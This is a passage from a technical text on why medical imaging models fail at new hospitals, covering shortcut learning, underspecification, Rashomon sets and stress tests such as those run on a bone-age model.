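The most direct evidence came from altering images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top of the frame, where they usually appear in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about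 700. These are single examples, but they show that the models used the markers and the position of the shoulders.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They first cropped the images to the lungs to exclude dates, letters and arrows near the edges.

| COVID-19 images from | Pneumonia images from | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
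|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, so the first network tended to give pneumonia patients higher scores than COVID-19 patients. The most likely explanation is that COVID-19 images from the new sources looked more like the NIH's images than Hannover's. Using training images of both classes from one region helped, but the network still lost most of its advantage over chance.

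The team also tried to repair the first network by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images and 80 pneumonia images from sources it had not seen. Its accuracy on those sources improved. But the new COVID-19 images all came from Valencia and the new pneumonia images from an American collection called CheXpert, so the network could have improved simply by learning to tell the two sources apart. The researchers acknowledge that maps of the image areas that influenced its predictions did not show whether this had happened.

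### Shortcuts that survive an external test

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the clue the model relies on stops working at the new hospital. The chest tube used to treat pneumothorax works as a clue almost everywhere. In an invented example, 80% of the pneumothorax patients in an external test set already have a tube, as do 2% of the other patients. A model that detects only tubes would reach an AUC of 0.89 on this test set, but 0.5 among emergency patients who have no tubes yet.

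Zech and colleagues mention portable scanners as a similar case. Staff bring them to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so a pneumonia model could learn to give every portable X-ray a higher score. The model might do well at many hospitals, since they all follow this practice, but the higher score wouldn't help a doctor, who already knows which patients are too ill to move.

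COVID-19 detectors had clues of this kind too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at outside hospitals as well as at the original ones. The difference in shoulder position between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets. From this they conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. That estimate is loose because, for sex and beam direction, they showed that the clue was available to a detector but not how much their detectors relied on it.

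A model that has passed tests at ten hospitals can still be unsuitable for another if all those tests used patients who had already been treated. An external test needs patients at the stage of care where doctors will use the model.

### Balancing the hospitals and cleaning the images

The simplest repair is to give every hospital in the training set the same disease rate. When Zech and colleagues did this, the internal AUC (0.739) was close to the AUC at Indiana (0.732). Balancing the rates made the internal result a better estimate of performance at a new hospital. Whether balancing also improved the model is less clear, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana AUCs with and without it overlap.

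Balancing also has drawbacks. To equalise disease rates across hospitals, developers must discard images or give some of them more weight, and there are few images of rare diseases to spare. Even if two hospitals have equal rates, their departments may not, so a model can still learn to recognise the department instead of the disease.

Another fix is to remove the clues from the images. Covering the markers is easy, but the results above suggest it isn't enough, because Ben Ahmed and colleagues still found a large gap after cropping the images to the lungs. Their crops were rectangular, so they still included some other anatomy and any traces the machine left in the lung area of the image.

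Corrections to the whole image have done better where the main difference is the scanner. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) proposes a form of histogram matching for mammograms (breast X-rays), which adjusts pixel values so that the spread of dark and bright pixels matches a common reference, ignoring the black background. It beat well-known training methods designed for unfamiliar hospitals at classifying breast density on two outside datasets. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the result may not carry over to cancer detection because density is partly a matter of brightness. Krois and colleagues adjusted brightness and contrast in dental X-rays, but this did not help.

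Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning–based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via a Unified Model*, replaced prostate MRI scans with generated versions in a common style. The AUC for detecting suspicious lesions rose from 0.73 to 0.79 over all test cases, and from 0.49 to 0.76 under the least favourable scanner settings. The larger gain suggests that the original model could detect lesions but failed on those scans because of how they looked. Converting the images does not correct for differences between hospitals in their patients or labelling rules.

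### Training on more hospitals

With enough hospitals in the training data, a clue that works at only one of them becomes less useful. In *Single-center versus multi-center biparametric MRI radiomics approach*, Bleker, Yakar and colleagues compared prostate cancer models trained on data from one centre, using one manufacturer's scanners, with models trained on data from several centres. Only the multi-centre models worked at other centres, and they also matched the single-centre model on data from its own centre.

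Adding images from the target scanners to the training set helps more for some types of scan than for others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) describes experiments that added these images in varying proportions. They made little difference for CT, where models already transferred well between manufacturers. They helped more for prostate MRI, but only when Siemens images were added for models trained on other machines. Models trained on Siemens images already worked well on the other machines. Developers therefore can't assume that if a model trained on scanner A works on scanner B, a model trained on B will work on A.

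Training on data from more hospitals helps only if each hospital contributes both sick and healthy patients, if possible in similar proportions across hospitals. In the COVID-19 datasets, each hospital supplied a different class. The pooled model of Zech and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because Mount Sinai supplied most of the pneumonia cases.

### Training methods that ignore the site

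Other methods change the loss function so that the model gains nothing from hospital clues. In adversarial training, a second network tries to identify the hospital from the features that the main network computes. The main network then minimises

disease loss − λ × hospital loss,

so it does better when its features predict the disease and the second network fails. The number λ sets how much weight the second goal gets.

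This approach can conflict with detecting the disease when disease rates differ between hospitals. In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, a perfect pneumonia detector would also reveal the hospital, because about 92% of the pneumonia images in the mixed test set came from Mount Sinai. Features that carried no information about the hospital could therefore not fully describe the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods of this type cannot work on the COVID-19 datasets, where an image's source determines its label. Balancing disease rates across hospitals first would remove the conflict caused by unequal rates.

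Another family of methods looks for a rule that works equally well at every training hospital. Variance Risk Extrapolation (VREx) minimises

sum of R_e + λ × variance of R_e,

where R_e is the model's average loss at hospital e. A model that relies on a clue found at only some hospitals will tend to have unequal losses, and the second term penalises that. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) instead adds a penalty when the best final step from features to prediction differs between hospitals.

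*Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (Vo, Zare and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with ordinary training. The researchers trained cancer classifiers on five mammogram datasets from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus, and tested them on datasets from Egypt and Sweden. The table shows the AUCs on these outside datasets for an older network design (ResNet34) and a newer one (ConvNeXt-tiny).

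| Training method | ResNet34, Egypt | ResNet34, Sweden | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully optimised | 0.740 | 0.664 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Ordinary, as IRM with λ = 0 | 0.652 | 0.549 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
| VREx | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.785 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.709 | 0.580 |

Fully optimised ordinary training performed best in every comparison. The second row shows ordinary training run through the IRM program with the penalty switched off. Papers on these methods often use this as a baseline, which may explain why some earlier ones were more optimistic. VREx with ResNet34 outperforms that baseline in both countries but does worse than fully optimised ordinary training.

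Vo and colleagues conclude that developers should collect data from more countries rather than rely on such methods. They did not train a comparison model on fewer countries, so their results support the advice against relying on these methods better than the advice to collect data from more countries. The table also gives one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

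Results were more favourable in prostate MRI. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six such methods with ordinary training. The researchers left out one group of images at a time, trained on the rest and tested on that group. In grading how aggressive a cancer was, the best method reached an average AUC of 0.678 on unfamiliar images, against 0.613 for ordinary training, a statistically significant difference. However, picking the best of six methods by its test result tends to overstate its advantage, and an AUC of 0.678 is still too low for a doctor to rely on.

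Based on these comparisons, developers can't expect any of the tested methods to beat well-run ordinary training at a new hospital. Methods that target a known difference between hospitals, such as the scanner's image style, have a better record than those that try to make a model ignore the hospital in general.

### Newer pretrained models

Many recent medical models are first pretrained on large sets of images, often together with their written reports, and then adapted to a task. Indirect evidence so far suggests that this pretraining does not make the features a model learns less dependent on the hospital, although its breadth might be expected to.

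*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measures how closely pairs of models, drawn from a set of 18, agree on 2,500 chest X-rays. The source dataset alone explained 48% of the variation in agreement between X-rays, and the 14 medical findings explained 10%. These shares partly overlap because datasets differ in their patients and camera angles. After allowing for the other factors, the source still explained 13.8% and the findings 0.7%. The source of an image therefore affects how these models represent it. However, agreement between models does not measure accuracy, and the result does not show whether a diagnosis based on these representations would use the source.

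Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tested more directly whether models encode the source of an X-ray. They trained image-text models on a Spanish collection of X-rays and reports, then froze them. A simple classifier trained on the frozen models' features could identify the source of X-rays in another collection. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) applies a similar test to models for microscope images of tissue.

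Bouaziz and colleagues also tried to remove the source information. Changing how the network normalises each image removed the most, but it also reduced accuracy the most. Adversarial training removed less of the information, with a smaller loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, they used adversarial training to adapt a model from NIH images to the CheXpert collection. The AUC on CheXpert rose and then fell as they increased the weight on the adversarial term. A developer would therefore need labelled images from the new hospital to choose the weight, although the method's main attraction is that it is meant to work without them.

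The collection doesn't record which hospital each image came from, so the "source" was the name of the image's folder. A folder may reflect a hospital, a scanner or just how someone organised the files. The image-text models were also weak. The better one ranked the matching report first among 6,800 candidate entries for 0.06% of X-rays from the outside collection, compared with 0.015% by chance. Repeated report texts make this test harder, but models this weak are still a limited guide to the best current ones.

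The choice of starting weights, made before any of these repairs, had a clearer effect. Bouaziz and colleagues trained the same network on NIH labels from two sets of pretrained weights and tested it on CheXpert. When they trained only the last layer, the AUC was 0.87 with weights pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays and 0.82 with weights pretrained on everyday photographs. When they also trained the last block, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85. They no longer have the records of individual runs, so nobody can check whether these differences exceed the variation between random seeds.

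## What underspecification is

The hospital shortcuts described so far help a model predict the labels in its training data, so every well-trained model from the pipeline uses them. But sometimes a sign of disease and a hospital marker predict the labels equally well. One training run may then produce a model that relies on the sign, and another run may produce a model that relies on the marker. Both models get the same score in an internal test.

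D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. They consider this a key reason that models that test well behave badly in real use.

### The formal definition

The definition builds on the risk R(f), a model's average loss on cases from P, which becomes R_P(f) here because a second distribution now matters too. D'Amour and colleagues write F for the set of all models the pipeline could choose from, which for a neural network means every possible setting of its weights. Within F is a smaller set, F*, of models whose risk on P is close to the lowest achievable. They do not put a number on "close". With a small tolerance ε, the set is

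F* = { f in F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest risk of any model in F.

Let Q be the distribution of cases at a new hospital, and R_Q(f) model f's average loss there. The models in F* all have nearly the same R_P, but this does not limit R_Q. If R_Q is low for some of them and high for others, performance at the new hospital depends heavily on which one the developer happened to keep, and the internal test could not guide that choice.

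In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues reworded the definition to say that an underspecified pipeline can produce many *distinct* models with equally strong test performance. The added word excludes models that differ only trivially. For example, swapping two internal units of a network, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the predictions. The test for accepting a model is part of the pipeline, so a developer can make the pipeline less underspecified without new training data or a new network, by adding a test that some of the equally good models fail.

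### An example with two features

In this invented example, each X-ray has only two features. The label y is +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it. The lesion sign L is +1 if the image shows a lesion and −1 if it does not. The marker M is +1 or −1 depending on which of two hospitals took the image. The model computes

f = a × L + b × M

and calls the patient diseased if f is above 0. Training sets the weights a and b.

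In the training data, all the diseased patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, and the lesion sign is always right. So L = M = y in every case, and f = (a + b) × y. Any two weights that sum to 1 reproduce every label, so F* contains every model with a + b = 1. A larger internal test would not distinguish these models, because L and M also match in every new case from P.

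At a new hospital the lesion sign is still always right, but the marker is random, so it matches the label only half the time. When it matches, all these models are correct. When it doesn't match, M = −y and f = (a − b) × y, which has the right sign only if a is larger than b.

- With weights (0.6, 0.4), f = 0.2 × y in the mismatched cases, so the model still makes no errors.
- With weights (0.4, 0.6), f = −0.2 × y in those cases, so the model is wrong about half of all patients.

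At the new hospital, the second model ranks a diseased patient below a healthy one only when the marker is wrong for both, which happens in a quarter of pairs. Its AUC is therefore 0.75, even though half its yes-or-no answers are wrong.

The starting weights determine which model the developer gets. Suppose training lowers the squared error, (f − y)². Each step changes a in proportion to the error times L, and b in proportion to the error times M. Since L and M are always equal in training, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.4, 0.6). If a random seed sets the starting weights, it also determines whether the model works at the new hospital.

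D'Amour and colleagues connect this kind of failure to a lack of positivity, which in causal inference means that some combinations of features never occur in the data. Here the training data contain no lesion with the "healthy" hospital's marker. Adding a few such cases only partly fixes this. If the marker is wrong in one training case in 1,000, the weights (1, 0) become the only perfect solution. But the model with weights (0.4, 0.6) makes one error per 1,000 internal cases, so it still belongs to F* for any reasonable tolerance. Training also corrects the difference between the weights about 1,000 times more slowly than it corrects their sum, so if a developer stops when the loss levels off, most of the initial difference will probably remain.

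### Structural failure

Now suppose the lesion sign is right in 90% of the training cases and the marker in 95%, with independent errors, and that half the patients have the disease. The two features disagree in 14% of cases: in 9.5% only the marker is right, and in 4.5% only the lesion sign is. The model that performs best on internal data therefore follows the marker whenever they disagree. The table shows the share of correct answers for a model that follows the marker when they disagree and for one that follows the lesion sign.

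| | Both features always right in training | Lesion sign right in 90%, marker in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, follows lesion sign | 100% | 90% |
| Internal test, follows marker | 100% | 95% |
| New hospital, follows lesion sign | 100% | 90% |
| New hospital, follows marker | 50% | 50% |

In the second column, the worse model scores higher on the internal test. Every retraining that does well on that test gives the marker more weight, and every resulting model fails in the same way at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural, because internal accuracy on the training data conflicts with the behaviour the developer wants. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled hospitals failed in this way. An underspecified pipeline has no such conflict, since some of the models with the best internal results also work elsewhere.

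Underspecification and structural failure need different remedies. If a pipeline is underspecified, the developer may be able to find a good model among those it already produces, provided there is a way to test for one. After a structural failure, all the models are bad, so the developer has to change the data or the goal of training.

One pipeline can also have both faults. Its training data might reward using some hospital clue but not determine whether the model uses the marker or the brightness of the image borders. The retrained models would then all lose accuracy at a new hospital, but by different amounts.

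### What one failed external test can establish

A developer who has only one model and finds that it is right half the time at a new hospital cannot tell which column of the table applies. The hospital might also have harder cases or different labelling rules, which could explain the errors without either fault.

D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between retrained models as the sign of underspecification. If retrained models score alike on internal tests but differ at the new hospital by more than chance would explain, the pipeline doesn't determine that behaviour. If they all fail to the same degree, a structural failure is more likely, but not certain, because retraining may reach only a small part of F*. In the two-feature example, a pipeline that always starts with both weights at 0 always ends at (0.5, 0.5), even though many other solutions fit just as well.

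Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tackle this problem by deliberately searching for different models. They train several networks at once and penalize any two that respond to the same changes in the input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients. A network's input gradient lists how much its score changes when each input changes slightly. In the two-feature example the gradient is (a, b), so the penalty is zero for a pair such as the model that uses only the lesion sign, (1, 0), and the model that uses only the marker, (0, 1). A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that would never occur in natural images. They used this method to train three models that gave the same answers to most questions about photographs but relied on different parts of the images.

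Underspecification has been diagnosed in mammography models without any such comparison. Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, tested 11 models, and an ensemble that combined their scores, on patients at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The ensemble was less accurate there than in its original population in Washington state. They concluded that such models "may be at risk of underspecification". Kennedy, in *Deep-Learning Mammography Models at Risk of Poor Generalizability*, a trade-press report on the study, went further, stating that underspecification had occurred because the training and validation groups were too narrow.

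The study cannot establish this because nobody retrained any of the 11 models to see whether equally good copies would perform differently at UCLA. Six teams built the models using their own designs, so differences between the models would not show what any one training pipeline leaves undetermined. All 11 did worse than the radiologists, but the cause could equally be a structural failure or difficult cases.

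Hsu and colleagues also offer a more specific explanation for part of the loss. Most of the models were developed on public datasets that usually left out women who had already had breast cancer, and scars from breast surgery can look like cancer on a mammogram. This difference in patient mix could also involve underspecification, since training images without scars don't determine how a model should respond to scars. Retrained copies of a model might then differ on these women, but checking this would require training them.

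Part of the confusion comes from a looser definition in a post on Google's research blog. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Kennedy's article uses almost the same words. Taken alone, this definition also covers structural failures, such as when a developer wants a model to recognise lesions but rewards it only for predicting labels. The rest of the post is closer to the paper, treating structural mismatch as a separate, known problem and looking for differences between training runs.

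### Three simple models

Underspecification does not require a deep network or a flawed model. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − I / D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious on average. The researchers generated an epidemic from the model's own equations and then estimated β and D from the early infection counts alone. The model was therefore exactly right, and only two numbers were unknown.

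Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S / N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. Suppose infections grow by 0.1 per day. One pair that fits is β = 0.3 and D = 5 days, and another is β = 0.15 and D = 20 days. The standard formula for the peak share of people infected at once is

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

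which gives about 6% for the first pair and 30% for the second. A health service that planned for the first epidemic would be overwhelmed by the second, although the two look the same in the early data. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model, the value of D at which they started the search determined which pair it returned, and so determined the forecast.

Their second example is a random-feature model, a network with two layers of weights. The first layer is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the second. D'Amour and colleagues proved that large networks of this kind have almost the same risk on P whatever the random draw. But for any one of these networks, shifting all the inputs slightly in a suitable direction greatly increases its error, while barely affecting a network with a different first layer. Their simulations agreed with the calculation.

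The researchers chose the direction of the shift using the weights of the network they wanted to damage. The way a new scanner changes images doesn't depend on any model's weights, so the theorem does not predict how much equally accurate models will differ at a hospital that uses one. It does rule out a general guarantee that models with equal internal risk are equally robust.

The third example uses data from real patients. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group closely correlated variants and include one from each group. The choice hardly matters within the training population. But the variants may be less closely correlated in another population, and a variant that predicted the trait only because people often inherited it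 with the causal variant may stop predicting it.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from UK Biobank, a large British research database, by varying which variant represented each group. All of them performed about equally well on held-out people from the mainly British training population. Performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order in both and 0 would mean no relation. Choosing the score that did best on the British data would therefore be a poor way to find one that works for the other group.

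The wider spread in the second population is better evidence than the low correlation, which would not prove much by itself because the order of scores that barely differ is nearly arbitrary. One of the 1,000 scores used variants chosen by a standard method. It did slightly better than random choice on British data but had no advantage on the other data, so the usual procedure did not protect researchers from the problem.

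### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces the name "Rashomon set" to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder never converge on a single truth. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as

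R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε },

where err(f) is a model's error on a test set, f₀ is a reference model that performs acceptably, and ε is the extra error allowed. This is nearly the same as F*, except that it uses measured error in place of true risk and a reference model in place of the best possible one.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in a Rashomon set give different answers for the same case. One measure of it is ambiguity, which *Data as a Lever* (2025) defines as the share of test cases that can receive conflicting predictions from two models in the set. Lockfisch and colleagues found this kind of disagreement between equally valid chest X-ray models. It affects patients at the original hospital, even without distribution shift.

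Underspecification can be severe even when ambiguity on the internal test is zero. In the two-feature example, all weights that sum to 1 give identical predictions in training, but at the new hospital half the cases can receive conflicting predictions. High accuracy limits how much multiplicity an internal test can reveal. Two models that give yes-or-no answers disagree on a case only when one of them is wrong, so two models with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of internal cases. At another hospital, both their error rates and their disagreement may be much larger.

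A closer match is decision-basis multiplicity, in which models reach the same decision using different features. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are an example, since they use different features but give the same decision for every training case. This is harder to establish for real networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but cautions that low agreement between scores is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

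Teney and colleagues make disagreement on shifted data an explicit part of the definition of underspecification. They measure its degree as a ratio of volumes, vol(H′) / vol(H). H is the set of all models, and H′ is the largest subset whose members have low loss on the training and tuning data but disagree with one another on almost every case from the shifted distribution. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, which makes the formula hard to apply. With yes-or-no answers, at least two of any three models agree on a given case, so H′ could never contain more than two models. Even the weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) could not both belong to H′, because they disagree on only half the new hospital's cases.

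### Is underspecification a separate cause of failure?

Some researchers do not treat underspecification as a separate phenomenon. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists the paper by D'Amour and colleagues among studies of the Rashomon effect. Teney and colleagues call the two ideas almost synonymous, except that the Rashomon effect does not concern shifted data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, defines multiplicity as any variation across the Rashomon set that matters in context, which would make underspecification one type of multiplicity. The separate name is still useful to hospitals, because most of this research measures how models disagree on data like the training data. In the review, 35% of the papers cover predictive multiplicity, while only about 24% cover types other than conflicting predictions and explanations.

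Teney and colleagues also argue that the finding follows from a known impossibility, since lowering the loss on cases from P does not constrain a model's behaviour on cases that P never produces. Every pipeline is therefore underspecified for some conceivable hospital, so calling one underspecified explains little. But we cannot predict from this theory how much models from an ordinary pipeline will differ at the hospitals that might use them. D'Amour and colleagues measured such differences in models for retinal photographs, skin conditions and kidney injury, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was surprisingly common.

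The word "cause" is harder to defend, because underspecification alone does not make a model less accurate at a new hospital. The journal version calls it a failure mode distinct from structural mismatch between the training data and the place of use. In the two-feature example, though, both models remain perfect until the marker stops matching the label. That distribution shift causes the loss of accuracy, and underspecification explains why it affects one model and not the other, which looked just as good. Because both are part of the explanation, evidence of a shift is not evidence against underspecification.

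The boundary between underspecification and structural failure also depends on the amount of data. If the marker were right in 95.0% of training cases and the lesion sign in 94.9%, the failure would strictly be structural, because following the marker is slightly more accurate. But in an internal test of 1,000 cases, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a model that follows the marker from one that follows the lesion sign. Training could also produce either one by chance, so for the developer this is the same as underspecification.

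Whether a pipeline is underspecified also depends on what counts as part of it. If a developer fixes the random seed, the pipeline returns a single model, at least on the same hardware. Strictly, it is then no longer underspecified, even though the model is just as arbitrary as before. If the pipeline includes the choice of network design, almost any pipeline can return models that differ somewhere. A claim of underspecification is therefore hard to assess unless the researchers report which choices they varied and how closely the resulting models matched on the internal test.

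## Stress tests that regroup or alter existing images

In the two-feature example, a model that followed the lesion sign and one that followed the hospital marker got the same internal results because the two features always matched. A tester can tell the models apart by changing the images so that the features no longer match, for example by pasting one hospital's marker onto the other hospital's X-rays, and then running both models again. This simple stress test needs no new patients, only a clear requirement that the internal test does not check.

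D'Amour and colleagues express the requirement as a contract, an explicit statement of how the model should behave that a test could prove false. For example, "changing the left/right marker should not change whether the model flags the patient" is specific enough because every changed decision counts against it, whereas "the model should be robust" is too vague.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

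D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test, which differ in how the tester handles the existing cases and what the tester measures.

| Type | What the tester does | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits the test set by a feature, such as sex, scanner or the presence of a chest tube | The difference in performance between the groups |
| Shifted | Changes the whole test set in one specific way | Performance on the changed set, compared with the original |
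| Contrastive | Alters each image and pairs it with the original | How much the outputs for the same image differ |

For a stratified test, let M be any measure of performance and A the feature that defines the groups. The tester computes

M(cases with A = a) − M(cases with A = b).

In a hypothetical test set, 80 of 100 pneumothorax patients already have a chest tube. The model catches 76 of these 80, but only 8 of the 20 patients without a tube. Its sensitivity is 84% overall, but 95% with a tube and 40% without one. A model that had learned to detect tubes would produce this gap, but a model that had learned to detect pneumothorax itself might too, if untreated cases are smaller and harder to see. Groups that differ in one feature usually differ in others, so it is easier to find a problem with a stratified test than to identify its cause.

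In a shifted test, the tester applies an alteration T, such as lowering the contrast, to every image and leaves the labels unchanged. The resulting pairs (T(X), Y) follow a new distribution, P′. Testers can also obtain P′ by collecting images with a different instrument, so an external test is loosely a shifted test in which many things change at once.

A contrastive test can use the same altered images, but the tester compares f(x) with f(T(x)) for each image and counts how often the decision changes. This count includes changes that cancel out in an average. If lower contrast turns 20 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same, but the tester counts 40 changed decisions. The tester also doesn't need to know the correct answers, only that the alteration should not affect them. DeGrave and colleagues ran a contrastive test on single images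 when they swapped the markers between two X-rays.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester takes 200 chest X-rays, 40 of them with pneumonia, and pastes another hospital's marker into the corner of each. The model's decision changes for 14 images (7%). A standard formula for proportions (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. The test required that no decision change, so the model fails. The interval gives a likely range for how often the marker would change the model's decision on similar X-rays.

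The tester should also check whether the changes go mostly in one direction. Suppose adding the marker makes the model flag 12 patients it hadn't flagged before and stop flagging 2 others. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the marker probably raises the scores. The tester should also paste a blank patch of the same size into the same corner. If that changes as many decisions, the model is reacting to the pasted edges or the covered corner rather than to the marker.

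These changes would barely affect the AUC, because a score can cross the threshold, and so change what happens to the patient, while passing only a few other scores. The test set contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. Suppose the 12 newly flagged patients are healthy, the other 2 have pneumonia, and only these 14 scores move. If each score passes three cases of the other class as it crosses the threshold, 42 pairs change from the correct order to the wrong one, and the AUC falls by 42 / 6,400, or less than 0.01. Specificity, however, falls by 7.5 percentage points (12 of 160) and sensitivity by 5 (2 of 40).

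### A proposal for radiology

Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) brought these ideas to radiologists, for whom stress tests were still new, in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. They distinguish narrow generalisability, which means doing well on new cases from the training distribution, from broad generalisability, which means also doing well on cases from a different distribution. Overfitting is the main obstacle to narrow generalisability, and they name underspecification as a further obstacle to broad generalisability.

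Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises the proposal by Eche and colleagues for the journal that published it. Developers can improve narrow generalisability mostly during training, by using more data or a simpler model. For broad generalisability, they also need a better evaluation that shows whether the model relies on signs that stay informative when the data change. Eche and colleagues suggest building such tests by modifying images or stratifying the test set.

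They hope that stress tests will become as standard in radiology as crash tests are in the car industry. The comparison is a good one because both tests recreate a foreseeable danger instead of waiting for accidents. But crash tests follow fixed protocols with agreed scores, which radiology doesn't have. Crashing one car also shows how every car of its type would perform, because the factory builds them all alike, whereas a retrained copy of a medical model may get a different result on the same stress test.

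Eche and colleagues also claim that stress tests can "assure" broad generalisability. This is too strong, because although stress tests can rule out a model that fails, passing one shows only that the model meets the requirement the tester thought to check.

### The bone-age model

The best-known stress test in radiology used a model that had already passed an external test. Doctors estimate a child's bone age, or skeletal maturity, from an X-ray of the hand and compare it with the child's real age to detect growth disorders. In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a competition for models that estimate bone age, which the company 16Bit won. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024) describe the winning model and their tests of it in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*.

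The team tested the model internally on 1,425 images from the competition and externally on 1,202 images from the Digital Hand Atlas, a public collection. According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report on the team's conference talk, the model's average error was 6.9 months on the atlas images, which was not significantly different from its error on the competition images.

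The researchers then altered every image to imitate differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays. They rotated and flipped the images, changed the brightness and contrast, swapped black and white, added a left/right marker, and lowered the resolution. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the published study, reports 21 comparisons between altered and original images. The average error was significantly higher on the altered images in 15 of them. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21.

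Turning the atlas images upside down lowered the average predicted bone age from 135.2 to 97.8 months, a drop of about three years. It also raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months.

Santomartino and colleagues also counted clinically significant errors, because a doctor can't tell from an error in months whether the diagnosis would change. They classed a child's development as normal if the bone age was within two standard deviations of the average for the child's real age, and as delayed or advanced otherwise. An error was clinically significant if it put the child in the wrong class. Upside-down images produced 30% more of these errors than the originals. The researchers could count these errors only in the atlas, because the competition data did not include the children's real ages.

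Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* wrongly reports that the model made clinically significant errors in 57% of its readings of atlas images. The 57% is the share of image alterations that significantly raised the rate of such errors.

Horizontal flips, contrast changes and an added "L" marker did not significantly change the model's error on the internal competition images but increased it on the external atlas images. A developer who ran the stress test only on the internal images would have concluded that the model could handle all three alterations. However, the conference report lists markers as the only alteration with no significant effect, so the evidence is weaker for markers than for rotation.

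In practice, somebody might notice an upside-down X-ray before the model read it. The researchers did not check the quality of every altered image as a clinic might, which could make the model look worse than it would be in use. But both datasets were carefully curated, which could make it look better. Software can also do some of the checking. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) describes BoneXpert, a bone-age program that rejects images it is at risk of misreading. A stress test of such a program should report how many altered images the program rejected as well as how many it misread.

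The version the team tested is no longer available, and 16Bit now sells a product called Physis. *Comparative Analysis of Bone Age Estimation*, a study of 74 Indian children, found that Physis's estimates differed from the children's real ages by 1.24 years on average, compared with 0.76 years for readings made by hand with a standard atlas. These figures aren't comparable to the 6.9 months above, because a healthy child's bone age can differ from their real age. They also don't measure how well Physis handles rotated images.

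### Raising the severity step by step

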